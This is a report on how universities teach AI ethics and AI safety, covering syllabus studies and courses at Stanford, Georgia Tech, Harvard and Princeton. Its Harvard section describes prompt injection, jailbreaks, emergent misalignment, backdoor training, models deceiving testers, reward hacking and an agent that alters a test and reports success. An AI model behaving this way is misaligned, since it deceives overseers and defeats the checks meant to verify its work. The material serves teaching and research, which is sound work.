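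The ethics content in the technical courses mainly covered bias, fairness and privacy, usually in the last two classes. One instructor planned to discuss ethics only "if time allows". Only 12% of the technical courses in the larger collection these came from mentioned ethics at all.

Three of the technical courses taught *differential privacy*, a way to publish statistics about a group while revealing little about any member. Suppose a survey asks people whether they have taken illegal drugs. Each person secretly tosses a coin. On heads they answer truthfully, and on tails they toss again and say yes for heads or no for tails. A drug user then says yes with probability 0.75 and anyone else with probability 0.25. If 40% of people say yes, the share p who have taken drugs satisfies 0.25 + 0.5p = 0.4, so p is 30%.

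The formal definition requires that no answer be more than e^ε times as likely from one person as from another. Here the factor is 3, so ε is about 1.1, and a smaller ε would mean better protection. Students can prove all this, so the topic suits a technical course. But the proofs don't establish whether anyone should be collecting the answers, and a course that treats privacy only as mathematics may never cover that question.

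For *AI Ethics Education in India* (2025), Mittal, Parthasarathy and Joshi collected 3,395 computing syllabi from India's 100 top-ranked engineering institutions and found substantive AI ethics content in 75, or 2.2%. The paper's percentages imply that about 45 of the 75 courses spent one session on AI ethics, 15 spent two, 10 spent a week, and 5 were entirely about it.

The share of AI courses that cover ethics is probably much higher than 2.2%, because the 3,395 courses covered computing in general and presumably included many on subjects such as databases, where few people would expect a session on AI ethics. The count may also be incomplete, since fewer than half of the institutions had accessible curricula on their websites and an instructor may discuss ethics without putting it in the syllabus.

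| Topic | Stand-alone American courses (31) | Indian courses with AI ethics content (75) |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and fairness | 87% | 18% |
| Law, policy and accountability | 55% | 32% |
| Philosophy and moral reasoning | 45% | 24% |
| Privacy | 32% | 42%, including legal aspects |
| Future of AI | 26% | no such category |
| Safety and robustness | no such category | 16% |

The two columns aren't fully comparable, since most of the Indian courses had only a session or two to fill and the researchers defined their topics differently. Even so, bias ranks first in one column and only fifth among the Indian study's eight topics. Mittal and colleagues suggest that Indian courses could use local cases, such as algorithmic bias linked to caste and religion, or Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system.

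Environmental harm gets little coverage in AI ethics courses. *Mapping Social and Environmental Dimensions in AI Ethics Education* (Hooper, 2026), a Florida International University study, examined 24 syllabi from 2023 to 2025 found through Google. Of 285 coded topics, 194 concerned effects on society, 9 concerned the environment, and another 9 concerned the distant future, including artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most intellectual work).

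Part of the difference comes from the coding rules, which count privacy, security and transparency as social topics, so most of the standard material in an ethics course qualifies. One person did the coding and a second scholar checked it, with agreement of at least 70%. That is loose, but the difference is so large that it would remain even if many of the codes were wrong. Garrett and colleagues had already called for more attention to sustainability in 2020. They wrote that the topic was missing from the courses they studied, although they also listed it among the topics that appeared once in the technical courses.

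### Asking a language model to look for justice

*A Justice Lens on Fairness and Ethics Courses in Computing Education* (Andrews, Kanubala and colleagues, 2025) evaluates 24 syllabi from 16 American institutions using OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The paper defines justice as giving people what they need to remove the particular barriers they face, which may require treating people differently. A team of seven wrote 20 criteria, each scored from 0 to 3, and the model scored the syllabi in four roles: instructor, head of department, internal evaluator and external evaluator.

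The model found plenty about fairness and ethics in the syllabi but much less about justice. It gave some of its lowest scores in the role of head of department, and Andrews and colleagues infer from this that administrators may give justice less priority. But one model produced all four sets of scores, and no head of department took part. The differences therefore show how the model imitates a job title, and real administrators might score the syllabi quite differently.

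Counting caused more trouble. When the researchers asked for general trends, the model invented syllabi that weren't in the collection, even at a setting that makes its answers vary very little. When prompts were vague, it used words such as "many" and "several" instead of numbers. The researchers checked the model's counts by hand, but some published figures are still inconsistent. They report that 64% of the courses were entirely about AI, which is impossible with 24 courses (15 would be 62.5% and 16 would be 66.7%). They also say that two of the six undergraduate courses focused on ethics, but give the share as 50% a few lines later.

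Another problem was that the instructions to the model put two related fairness measures in different categories, equal opportunity under "equality" and equalized odds under "equity". Equal opportunity is one half of equalized odds, the measure taught in Stanford's governance course. For loans, equal opportunity covers only the people who would repay. A course could therefore switch categories by teaching a slightly stricter version of the same measure.

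Counting textbooks is simpler and probably more reliable. Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction* was a main reading in four courses, and no other book was a main reading in more than three. AI ethics has no standard textbook, whereas validation and decision making under uncertainty each have one at Stanford.

### Correcting biased data at Georgia Tech

O'Neil's 2016 book is also the required text for Georgia Tech's online graduate course *AI Ethics and Society*. *CS 6603 Syllabus* (Mandala, 2026) divides the summer course into modules on the effects of data on people, basic statistics, fairness in machine learning, and ways to reduce bias. For the first assignment, students need access to an account on a service that collects personal data, such as Instagram or Amazon. By the end of the course, they should be able to turn a biased dataset into "a more objective solution".

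A common technique called reweighing shows what this can involve. Suppose a bank has records of 100 past applicants. It approved 40 of the 60 in group A and 10 of the 40 in group B, so a model trained on the records may learn to favour group A. To counter this, a student can give each record the weight

w = P(group) × P(decision) / P(group and decision).

The numerator is the share of applicants who would have a given combination of group and decision if the two were unrelated, and the denominator is the share who actually have it. An approved applicant from group B gets a weight of 0.4 × 0.5 / 0.1 = 2, and one from group A gets 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.4 = 0.75. Rejected applicants get 0.67 in group B and 1.5 in group A. In the weighted data, the bank approves half of each group.

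This takes a few lines of code, but whether it makes the data fairer depends on why the approval rates differed. If loan officers turned away good applicants from group B, the weights partly correct for that. If more applicants in group B already had large debts, a model trained on the weighted data may approve people who can't repay. The records above are the same in both cases, so the student has to find out how the bank made its decisions.

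In Georgia Tech's *CS 6603*, homework projects count for 40% of the grade, two exams for 20% and a final project for 15%. Written critiques, discussions, exercises and quizzes make up the rest. Students need basic programming skills. Mandala promises not to penalise anyone's opinions but expects students to support them and to discuss the trade-offs. The recorded lessons include one on the difference between ethics and law, which comes before the first lesson on fairness.

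### How to Make a Moral Agent

Jared Moore and David Gottlieb's seminar at Stanford is about what makes anything, human or artificial, capable of acting rightly or wrongly. It includes very little about biased data. The course counts as both computer science and philosophy, and Moore and Gottlieb recommend that students take philosophy first. In spring 2026, they taught for more than a month before turning mainly to AI.

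Moore and Gottlieb began with what motivates people to act morally. David Hume argued that reason deals only with what is true or false and can't move anyone to act, so moral judgments must come from feelings. Bernard Williams argued that a reason can motivate people only by appealing to something they already care about. Moore and Gottlieb then assigned Christine Korsgaard's reply, based on Kant, that anyone who values anything must value their own humanity, and therefore other people's. In an optional reading, David Enoch objects to this kind of argument on the grounds that even if being an agent commits us to morality, someone could still ask why they should care about being an agent.

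This dispute has practical consequences for AI. If Hume is right, a system could reason perfectly and still have no motive to avoid harming anyone, so its designers would have to give it one. Korsgaard's view implies that a sufficiently good reasoner that values anything has a reason not to harm people, but designers would be rash to rely on this while philosophers still disagree about it.

Students next considered whether selfishness makes sense. Derek Parfit held that there is no self beyond physical and psychological resemblance over time. In one exercise, students imagined waking up in hospital and chose between ten hours of painful surgery that was already over and one hour still to come. Someone who prefers the ten hours cares about when the pain happens as well as how much there is, and may find it hard to say why the timing matters.

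Another part of the course explained cooperation through evolution and game theory. In one game from the slides for Moore and Gottlieb's lecture *Appropriateness*, two players who cooperate get 2 points each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting therefore earns one more point whatever the other player does. If players meet at random and imitate whoever does best, cooperation will die out.

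It can survive if similar players tend to meet. Suppose a player has a partner of the same type with probability r and a random partner otherwise, and let p be the share of cooperators in the population. The average scores are

cooperators: 2r + (1 − r)2p

defectors: r + (1 − r)(2p + 1).

The first minus the second is 2r − 1, so cooperators do better when r is above one half. Families living together or people choosing partners by reputation could produce this pattern. It doesn't require anyone to feel sympathy or reason about duty, although evolution may have produced such feelings because they help.

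A second game on the slides gives 4 points instead of 2 for mutual cooperation, so the best choice now depends on how much a player trusts the partner to cooperate. If the partner cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 4p on average and defecting earns 3p + (1 − p), so cooperating is better when p is above one half.

Students also played a game for extra credit. Two players each demanded a share of one grade point, and both got what they asked for if their demands totaled no more than 1. Otherwise, they got nothing. Most people would call an equal split fair, but other splits are also consistent with rational self-interest. For example, if one student is certain to demand 0.9, the other can do no better than to demand 0.1.

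In a television game show, two players can talk before each chooses to split a prize or steal it. Moore and Gottlieb point out that a promise to split is meaningless, because someone who plans to steal will make it too. Testers have the same problem with a model's statements of good intentions.

In May the class discussed whether AI systems could suffer, whether they deserve moral concern, and then how to test a model's moral competence. Moore and Gottlieb's *Moral evaluations* opens with the question of what to test. One reading covered Delphi, a system trained to judge everyday actions. If asked whether it was okay to help a friend spread fake news, Delphi might answer "it's bad". A correct verdict doesn't show that the system has detected what makes the action wrong. To check this, a tester could change the friend's name, which shouldn't affect the answer, and then replace the fake news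 with clearly labelled satire, which should change it.

For the class on moral benchmarks, students had 92 pages to read and another 121 to skim. The instructors expected readings to take about two hours per class, or 34 seconds a page on average. Perhaps for this reason, they listed readings roughly in order of priority and told students who fell behind to skip ahead to the next class.

The last new topic was alignment. Students read about Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. They also read a paper in which Joel Leibo and colleagues reject the search for a core of shared values and ask instead how societies function when their members want different things. The paper's answer is that people mostly act in ways that others consider appropriate. In a comment on the slides, someone, apparently a student, objects that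 this works only if people agree about what is appropriate. Moore and Gottlieb added a test case: surely people can agree that an AI shouldn't kill all of humanity to make paperclips.

According to Stanford's *Syllabus*, a project counts for 64% of the grade, participation for 20% and four short posts about the readings for 16%. Students can write an essay, run an experiment or plan an activity with people outside the class. One project from 2025 compared how people and language models answered a thought experiment about whom to save.

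Stanford's *Course Project* has an approximate marking scheme that gives the written report ten points, including two for a robust and creative effort, two for a finished piece of work, one for handing something in and one for citing a class source. No points are specifically for a sound argument or a well-designed experiment. A high grade therefore shows steady work more clearly than skill in moral reasoning, though the instructors would reply that grades aren't the point of the course.

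### Ethics inside technical courses

Embedded ethics teaches ethics within computer science courses. The best-known example is Harvard University's Embedded EthiCS, which Barbara Grosz and colleagues described in 2019. Philosophers prepare sessions on ethical problems that arise from each course's technical material. A machine-learning class might discuss discrimination, for example, and a database class might discuss privacy. Students who choose a philosophy seminar probably care about ethics already, but embedded ethics also reaches those who would never take one.

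Choosing between the two formats is partly a tradeoff between breadth and depth. Suppose a department has 200 students. An elective with 20 classes could teach 30 of them thoroughly but wouldn't reach the other 170. Two sessions in each of three required courses would reach all 200, but each student would get only six sessions, possibly from instructors who don't know what the others have covered.

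Wanheng Hu taught ethics sessions in Stanford's winter 2026 course on reinforcement learning. The slides for Hu's *Value Alignment* (2026) define the alignment problem as designing AI agents that do what we really want. This could mean what we intend, what we prefer or what is in our best interest. Suppose somebody asks a chatbot to assess a business plan. They intend to get an assessment and would prefer praise, but it may be in their best interest to learn that the plan will lose money.

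Hu then pointed out that the discussion had considered only the user. On a fourth interpretation, an aligned system does what is morally right. If a landlord asks for help keeping certain families out of a building, a system that follows the landlord's wishes is aligned in the first sense but not in the fourth. The ethics session bears directly on the mathematics, because a student who has just learned to maximise a reward has to decide which of the four interpretations the reward should represent.

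There is much less evidence about what students gain from either format. None of these syllabus studies tested students. Mittal and colleagues found no documented AI ethics assessment in any of the 75 Indian courses, although general exams may have covered the subject. More than 90% of the syllabi listed no dedicated ethics reading.

Research on related teaching is mixed. Garrett and colleagues cite a 2005 study of business undergraduates as evidence that ethics teaching within a discipline supports moral development. Mittal and colleagues cite a 2018 study of the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, and conclude that the code has had minimal documented effect on engineers' decisions. Reading a code is very different from taking a course, so the second study provides little evidence about either format.

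A better test would give the ethics session to some groups in a large course and an extra technical session to others. All the students would then complete a programming task containing an ethical problem that the instructions don't mention. If 40% of students would notice the problem without the ethics session and 55% with it, researchers would need about 170 students in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A large introductory course could have that many students, but a seminar would take many years to reach that number.

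### Who should teach it

If no philosopher is available, the computer scientist teaching a course may have to teach the ethics too. Deborah Raji, Morgan Scheuerman and Razvan Amironesei criticised the resulting "exclusionary pedagogy" in a 2021 paper, *You Can't Sit with Us*. They worry that computer scientists teach ethics with their own tools and leave out disciplines that have studied the same harms for much longer. In the bank example, a student who knows only about reweighing will treat unfairness as a fault in the data, while a historian or sociologist would ask how the bank came to treat the groups differently.

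Javed, Nasir and colleagues, in *Get Out of the BAG! Silos in AI Ethics Education* (2023), looked for divisions in AI ethics teaching across 166 courses at 105 universities. They used a topic model, a program that treats each syllabus as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of words that tend to occur together. Without a list of topics to look for, the model found ten, five of them about course administration. Two experts named the other five from their most probable words. The researchers also counted verbs that indicate what students have to do, such as remember, apply or create.

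They concluded that computer science departments teach students to build systems, multidisciplinary courses teach them to assess systems, and humanities and law departments teach them to govern systems. Media and society made up 31% of the content in humanities courses but 16% in computer science courses.

The verbs support the conclusion less well. If the four kinds of department had used words for creating things equally often, each would have had a 25% share. Computer science had 32% and the humanities had 25%. The researchers associate humanities and law with remembering and understanding, but law had the lowest share of words for remembering, and the humanities tied for the lowest share of words for understanding. Only five of the courses were in law, so one unusual syllabus could change the result for law considerably.

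Javed and colleagues warn that if technical departments do most of the teaching, society may look for technical solutions to ethical problems. In their collection, though, computer science departments taught 71 of the 166 courses and humanities departments taught 62. In Hooper's collection, 14 of 24 courses came from outside science and engineering. These figures count against the idea that computer scientists have taken over the subject, but the criticism could still apply to what is taught in computer science courses, whose students may never take a humanities course on AI.

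There is also a practical case for having computer scientists teach ethics. They teach the people who will build the systems, and Garrett and colleagues argue that students learn to see ethics as part of technical work when a technical course includes it. A visiting philosopher may find this harder to convey. These are reasons to involve computer scientists, but not to have them teach ethics alone. Harvard's arrangement keeps the advantage of involving them and brings in somebody trained in ethics.

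### One subject or two

The disagreement over whether AI ethics and AI safety are separate subjects is harder to resolve, partly because the boundary between them isn't obvious. Mittal and colleagues count safe reinforcement learning as a topic in AI ethics, but many engineers would call it engineering.

One argument for teaching AI ethics and AI safety separately is that their problems have different causes. Biased lending software may do exactly what the bank wants, so the remedy is to change what the bank wants or what the law allows. A model that hides its aims from testers does something its developers don't want, and they could agree completely about justice and still not know how to detect the deception. The first problem calls for knowledge of law and history and the second for skills such as interpretability, so a course that covers both may not teach either well.

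Teachers of ethics and teachers of safety also have reason to fear losing course time to each other. Ethics teachers can object that speculation about superintelligence distracts from people whom software is already harming. Safety teachers can answer that a society can replace a bad lending system and compensate its victims, but may be unable to recover after losing control of a very capable AI system. Hooper's sample suggests that superintelligence was unlikely to displace other topics in ethics courses.

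The case for a single subject starts from Hu's fourth interpretation. Researchers can't align a system without deciding what to align it with, and when people want different things, that is a question of ethics and politics. The two kinds of harm can also have the same cause. Lending software trained to reproduce past approvals and a robot rewarded for collecting dust both optimize for something easy to measure rather than something that mattered more. A company in a hurry may also skip the tests for both kinds of harm.

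The public debate doesn't neatly separate AI ethics from AI safety. The slides on existential risk in Moore and Gottlieb's *Alignment* quote an open letter from June 2024 that lists "the further entrenchment of existing inequalities" and human extinction in the same sentence. A course at Duke University in autumn 2025 likewise treated bias, fairness, justice and alignment to human values as central themes.

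The argument for teaching AI ethics and AI safety as one subject is strongest for the choice of goals and weakest for methods. Students from the two fields could benefit from several weeks together on whose wishes a system should follow and how it should treat everyone else. They would benefit less from a shared class on how to read a model's internal numbers or how anti-discrimination law applies to lenders, because each topic requires preparation that half the students wouldn't have.

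## Graduate seminars on frontier AI: Harvard, Princeton and Toronto

A graduate seminar can start closer to current research than an introductory course, because most of its students have already trained a neural network. Harvard, Princeton and Toronto have each set up a seminar on *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and each seminar uses its students' experience differently.

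### Getting into the Harvard seminar

Boaz Barak taught Harvard's first AI safety course, CS 2881R, in autumn 2025. He is a computer scientist with a background in the theory of computation and works part-time at OpenAI. Before planning the course, he asked other researchers what to include. He wrote in *Call for suggestions* (2025) that he wanted 80% of the course to be technical but also hoped to cover policy, forecasting and lessons from fields such as aviation and drug safety.

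*Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, by head teaching assistant Rinberg, reports that 274 people filled in an interest form and about 70 ended up in the class. About half the students were experienced undergraduates, and the rest were graduate students.

Applicants had to complete "homework zero" over the summer. Barak announced it in *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025), with a deadline of 4 August and up to $40 towards computing costs. Applicants had to reproduce a version of *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained to behave badly in one narrow way starts to behave badly in others. For example, a student might train a small model on bad medical advice, then ask it and the original model 100 questions unrelated to medicine. If the trained model gives 20 harmful answers and the original gives none, the training is the likely cause.

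Chooi, Siwek and Wang, who took the course, say they replicated a paper on *model organisms* of emergent misalignment. A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately give a fault so they can study the fault, much as biologists study a disease in mice.

The homework tested whether applicants could run a small experiment from start to finish, which a transcript doesn't show. It also favoured people with free time in July. The teaching staff also considered interest and background. The admitted students were therefore probably keener and better prepared than those in an ordinary elective, which matters for judging how well the course went.

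### The 2025 sessions

The class met on Thursdays for two and three-quarter hours. Students commented on the readings online beforehand, then heard a lecture and usually a short presentation by classmates who had run an experiment on the week's topic.

Barak planned to focus on measurement and scale. He wanted students to ask whether each danger and remedy would get better or worse as models grew. For instance, having people read a model's answers works less well as the answers get longer and harder to follow, while a method that relies on the model's own reasoning might work better as that reasoning improves.

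The second session, on how developers train language models, was one of the most technical. Students read about learning from human preferences and about DeepSeek-R1, a model whose developers used reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning.

Nicholas Carlini and Keri Warr of Anthropic taught the third session, on attacks, by video. According to Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025), it covered jailbreaks, protecting a model's parameters from theft, and *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as an email. The plan also included older software attacks in which a program treats data as commands. Programmers can largely prevent these by separating data from commands, but a language model receives both as text.

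Without a complete fix, engineers combine several imperfect protections, an approach called *defence in depth*. Three protections that each stop 90% of attacks will let through one attack in a thousand if they fail independently, but one in ten if the same attacks defeat all three.

The fourth session was about model specifications, the documents in which developers state how their models should behave. Students wrote their own in groups. Barak writes in *Learnings from AI safety course so far* (2025), posted in late September, that the discussion was fascinating but the exercise ran far over time, so he had to postpone that week's experiment and skip some material. Ziad Reslan of OpenAI then spoke about content policies, which set out what people may use a model for.

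The class discussed AI systems that help to build their successors and whether safety conflicts with capability, then held a session on models that deceive their developers. The guests at the session on deception were Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, whose organisations both study this danger.

The interpretability session had four remote speakers, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. One topic was the *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. Researchers hope that each nonzero entry will stand for a single recognisable idea. Another topic was *chain of thought*, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. This text is far easier to read than the internal numbers, but it may not show how the model reached its answer.

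Other sessions covered economics, emotional reliance on chatbots, and military uses and surveillance. The schedule still lists regulation and audits under the session on emotional reliance, which is probably left over from an earlier plan. One student complained that Barak changed topics and readings less than a week before class.

### Experiments in class

Nearly every week, a group of about four students presented an experiment for about 15 minutes. The plan for the second week was to find out whether telling a model that it is a particular famous person improves its answers. The program would choose among 10,000 names by giving each name i a number Pᵢ and picking it with probability

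πᵢ = e^(Pᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(Pⱼ).

It then puts "You are" and the name in front of the test questions and records the score r. The program can learn from this score with a *policy gradient*, which makes successful choices more likely. If b is the average score so far and η is the step size, the program adds η(r − b)(1 − πᵢ) to the chosen name's number and subtracts η(r − b)πⱼ from the number of every other name j.

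Suppose there are three names, all equally likely, and η is 3. If the chosen name scores 0.2 above average, its number rises by 0.4 and the other two fall by 0.2 each. The chosen name's probability rises from 33% to 48%. Developers use the same kind of update in reinforcement learning for language models, with whole answers in place of names.

The example also shows how much such training depends on what the program happens to try. If all 10,000 names stay about equally likely, 10,000 attempts will miss about 37% of them, and the best name may be among those.

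LessWrong's *CS 2881r* (2025), a collection of the class's forum posts, includes a student report on optimising prompts this way. Another report, for the eighth week, covers agents that cheat rather than fail. The plan for that week was to give a model impossible or conflicting tasks and see whether it lied. For example, a tester could ask a model for a program that passes two contradictory tests. The honest response is to say that no such program exists, but a model could instead alter one of the tests and report success.

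Barak had worried that students wouldn't have time to produce anything, but was pleasantly surprised. He thought even failed experiments were worth presenting, because researchers rarely hear about dead ends. Rinberg liked the presentations too, but thought they needed more guidance from staff. He also recommended giving credit for them, since students put in a lot of work and got none.

### Replication assignments

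A *replication assignment* asks students to reproduce a published result and vary it. Homework zero and the mini-project before the final project were both replication assignments. Students chose one of five papers, recreated a result, and changed something, such as the prompt wording, the model or the dataset.

Rinberg explains this format by saying that research projects are hard to grade, but staff can check a replication fairly easily by comparing the student's graph with the published one. The required variation also prevents students from just running the original researchers' code.

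His other reason is scientific. He writes that many AI safety papers amount to reporting that the researchers tried something and it worked. Universities can find out when these results stop holding and what the papers leave out. AI companies have less reason to do this, because carefully checking someone else's result rarely improves a product.

For the final project, most students worked in groups of two to four. They could extend a replication or pursue an open question, and each group could claim up to about $500 for computing. About two weeks after getting the assignment, they had to submit a one-page proposal and meet a teaching assistant. They then wrote a paper of five to ten pages in the format used by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and presented a poster.

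A project in Harvard's *Student Final Projects* (2025) shows how replication can support a claim but narrow it. Anthropic researchers had reported that a model could sometimes notice and name a concept they had planted in its internal numbers. The students got the same effect in a much smaller model, which succeeded 20% of the time, but the result depended heavily on how they worded the question. The model was better at judging how strongly they had planted the concept, with up to 70% accuracy.

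Another group studied *backdoors*, hidden behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. They trained 175 copies of a model, about 11 at each of 16 proportions of tampered training examples. Near the proportion at which half the copies acquired the backdoor, identical training data produced it in some copies but not others. A student who had trained only one copy could have confidently reported either result, so it matters to repeat an experiment even when nothing in it has changed.

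Two groups tried to identify which model had written a text. One picked the right model out of seven 89% of the time, where guessing would succeed about 14% of the time if each model wrote an equal share. The other told two particular models apart at least 90% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The scores are almost the same, but the first task was much harder. The second group was working on a different problem. A developer who knows the test questions in advance can train a model to disguise itself, so the group had a program invent new questions.

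These projects are better evidence of skill than a survey, but they probably make the class look stronger than it was. Harvard shows 19 projects, while Rinberg counts about 23. The students summarized their own findings. One project lists eight authors, so it is hard to know what each contributed.

### How students rated the course

Harvard's official evaluation covers 65 students, of whom 44 (68%) responded. Fewer than 44 answered each question. Scores in Harvard (2025) run from 1 to 5.

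| Question | Answers | Course mean | Department mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course overall | 35 (54%) | 4.43 | 3.99 |
| Readings and other materials | 34 (52%) | 4.41 | 4.13 |
| Assignments | 32 (49%) | 4.19 | 3.79 |
| Feedback on students' work | 32 (49%) | 3.59 | 3.68 |
| Difficulty (5 = very difficult) | 32 (49%) | 2.78 | not given |

The overall score is high, and missing ratings are unlikely to be the only reason. The 30 students who didn't rate the course would have had to give it about 3.5 on average to bring the class down to the department's mean. But only about one in four people who filled in the interest form ended up in the class, so the same score would be harder to get in a course that admits everyone.

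Feedback was the weakest point. Nine of the 32 students who rated it called it fair or unsatisfactory. Some students praised detailed comments on their projects, while others said they had received almost none.

Students spent an average of 5.5 hours a week on the course outside class, and none called it very difficult. One estimated one or two hours in most weeks, plus 10 to 15 hours for the projects and experiments. Another complained that having more than 150 pages to read led people to skim. Both comments are consistent with Rinberg's admission that the staff enforced the reading only lightly.

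Several students wanted more technical work, such as problem sets or deeper lectures on interpretability. One wrote that the course "doesn't use any real math", although the prerequisites included proofs and information theory. The schedule helps to explain these complaints, since four of the thirteen sessions were mainly about society and policy, covering content policies, economics, emotional reliance, and military uses and surveillance. Those four alone exceeded the 20% Barak had meant to leave for non-technical matters.

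Barak was already worried in September that students learn less when a class becomes too philosophical and they don't get enough practice. He also compared the course to a tasting menu because many of its topics deserve their own course, but he wasn't sure he wanted to change that. Rinberg thinks the number of assignments was right, though some students asked for more mini-projects.

Several students wrote that the project instructions came too late, although one found the expectations for the final project reasonable and clear. The staff introduced the project in early November, with a deadline in early December, and sometimes set assignments before writing the marking criteria. Rinberg recommends introducing the project and writing the criteria earlier. He believes students coped because they were largely working at graduate level and wanted to learn, and that an undergraduate course run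 the same way would have gone less well. That is a reason for caution about copying the course, even though half of this class were experienced undergraduates.

The harshest criticism was that the course "takes current industry work on AI safety as gospel". The student who wrote this said that much of the work was speculative and full of problems, and wanted far more whole-class discussion. The student also objected to Barak recording almost every meeting and putting it on YouTube, because this would keep any debate from becoming too controversial. The same passage appears under two questions, so it probably came from one person.

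Most other respondents disagreed, at least about the atmosphere. Of 29 students, 27 said they felt comfortable expressing views on controversial topics. Students who felt uncomfortable may have been less likely to answer, but the answers show no sign of widespread fear. In a separate questionnaire run by the staff, with 21 responses, a fair number of students wanted more time to challenge guest speakers, and only a few objected to the recordings.

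Of the 32 students who answered, 18 said the course had affected their plans for study or work quite a bit or very much. Their views on AI changed in different directions. One student came to see safety as the world's most important problem, while another learned not to fear AI's rapid growth. Harvard published no test from before and after the course, so these answers don't measure what students learned.

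### An instructor who works for OpenAI

Barak disclosed his position at OpenAI on the course page. He promised that the class would discuss models from several companies and encouraged students to use them. Anyone troubled by the conflict of interest could contact him, the other staff or the administration of Harvard's engineering school. He added that he would consider it a great success if his graduates worked in AI safety anywhere, including at OpenAI's competitors.

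The arrangement helps the course because Barak knows from the inside how a developer trains its models, and his contacts helped him get speakers whom students repeatedly named as the best part of the course. But Barak wrote in his September post that he can get speakers from OpenAI more easily than from other companies, and that he knows its methods better than theirs. He wasn't sure how well he was handling this problem.

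One reader was surprised that Barak found outside speakers harder to get, since many AI safety programmes get them and cold emails often work. Barak replied with a list of seven outside guests. Of the eleven guests named in that list or the schedule, four worked for OpenAI, three for Anthropic, and one each for Google DeepMind, Redwood Research, Apollo Research and METR, which tests what AI systems can do.

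By this count, companies that build frontier models supplied eight of the eleven speakers, though OpenAI alone didn't dominate the course. These companies disagree about many things, but all benefit if students believe that such models can be built safely. The schedule also names only OpenAI employees as guests for the sessions on content policies and economics, subjects on which a company's interests can easily differ from the public's and on which outside experts are not hard to find.

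A commenter on Rinberg's account objected that OpenAI openly wants to develop AI capable of *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The commenter thought this extremely dangerous and feared that courses like Barak's would neglect it in favour of short-term harms that could embarrass the companies. Barak did devote a whole session to the subject, but students can discuss how fast self-improvement might go without discussing whether OpenAI, Barak's employer, should attempt it.

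Another commenter replied that ties to OpenAI are acceptable if the instructor makes clear that many reasonable people consider the AI companies highly irresponsible. The commenter was more worried that universities rarely let people with the strongest fears about AI teach. That may be true, and it would be a reason to hire a wider range of instructors, but it doesn't settle what this one should do.

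Barak also wrote that the class discussion of model specifications might influence his thinking about future changes to the one he works with at OpenAI. Students may be glad that someone with influence was listening, but their coursework could help improve a company's product, and he has both a professional and an educational interest in what they say.

Students know to be careful after a disclosure, but they still don't have a second opinion. A student who hopes to work at one of these companies may hesitate to criticise its employees in a recorded class. Barak promised not to record outside speakers' talks if they asked him not to, but the course page mentions no such option for students. The course could have somebody without ties to the industry teach part of it, or make criticism part of the assignment, as Princeton does.

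### The second year at Harvard

Barak is teaching the course again this autumn. Barak (2026) lists the first six lectures, all on subjects the course covered in 2025. The first is again an introduction and the third, by Barak, is about how developers train language models. The table compares the other four.

| Subject | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer security | Week 3: Nicholas Carlini, Keri Warr | Week 2: Nicholas Carlini |
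| Recursive self-improvement | Week 6: no guest listed | Week 4: Dwarkesh Patel, Daniel Kokotajlo |
| Economics | Week 9: Ronnie Chatterji | Week 5: Erik Brynjolfsson, Chad Jones |
| Reward hacking | Week 8: Buck Shlegeris, Marius Hobbhahn | Week 6: John Schulman |

All four subjects now come earlier in the term. The security lecture's title has also changed, from one about jailbreaks and other attacks on models to "Cyber Capabilities", which suggests more attention to attacks that models could carry out.

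Barak invited Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, and Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, to the lecture on self-improvement. Students in Stanford's governance course also read *AI 2027*. In *CS 2881r Week 6 Recursive Self-Improvement* (2025), a student's notes from the previous year, the central question is when gradual gains turn into self-reinforcing acceleration.

If AI systems do all the research, whether progress speeds up depends on how much each doubling of their ability accelerates research and how much more research the next doubling needs. Suppose each doubling makes research go twice as fast, and the first takes 12 months. If each further doubling needs 1.4 times as much research as the one before, the next takes 12 × 1.4 / 2 = 8.4 months and the one after that 5.9 months, so progress speeds up. If each needs three times as much, the next two take 18 and 27 months, so progress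 slows down even with AI doing all the research. Researchers disagree about which case is closer to reality. The calculation also leaves out experiments that need more computer chips, which don't arrive faster just because the AI systems think faster.

The economics lecture has changed the most. In 2025 the listed guest was OpenAI's chief economist. In 2026 the guests were two academic economists, Brynjolfsson and Jones. Jones had co-written a paper on AI and economic growth that was on the 2025 reading list. This change partly answers the complaint that the course relied too much on industry.

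The sixth lecture, by Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, is called "Grading, Reward Hacking, and Alignment". *Reward hacking* means getting a high score without doing what the designer wanted, as the dust-collecting robot did. Grading matters because reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever scores well. Suppose a model's honest attempts at a problem score 0.3 on average, while a trick that fools the grader always scores 1. Even if the model tries the trick only once in a thousand attempts, each success makes the trick more likely, and it can eventually replace the honest attempts. A developer therefore has to find such tricks while they are still rare.

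Students still present experiments and write up the lectures in groups. The writers include several second- and third-year undergraduates, so the course still reaches well beyond graduate students.

### Princeton's paper debates

Peter Henderson's seminar at Princeton in spring 2025 covered many of the same topics, but students argued about research more than they reproduced it. Classes usually began with a short lecture or guest talk, followed by debates. Princeton University's *COS 598A* (2025) specifies a full panel of one presenter, two critics and two proponents, who discuss one or two papers for 30 to 45 minutes.

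The presenter first explained the paper in at most eight minutes. The proponents then argued for it as if they were reviewers who wanted a conference to accept it. The critics' replies had to be precise. They had to name the experiments that were missing, not just say that the experiments were unconvincing. The proponents answered, for instance by pointing to a section that dealt with the problem, and then the whole class joined in.

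Before class, students in the audience also wrote a few sentences about each paper and gave it a score of 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10. The scale has no midpoint, so they had to lean one way or the other. They scored the paper again after the debate, and the instructors shared the results of both rounds.

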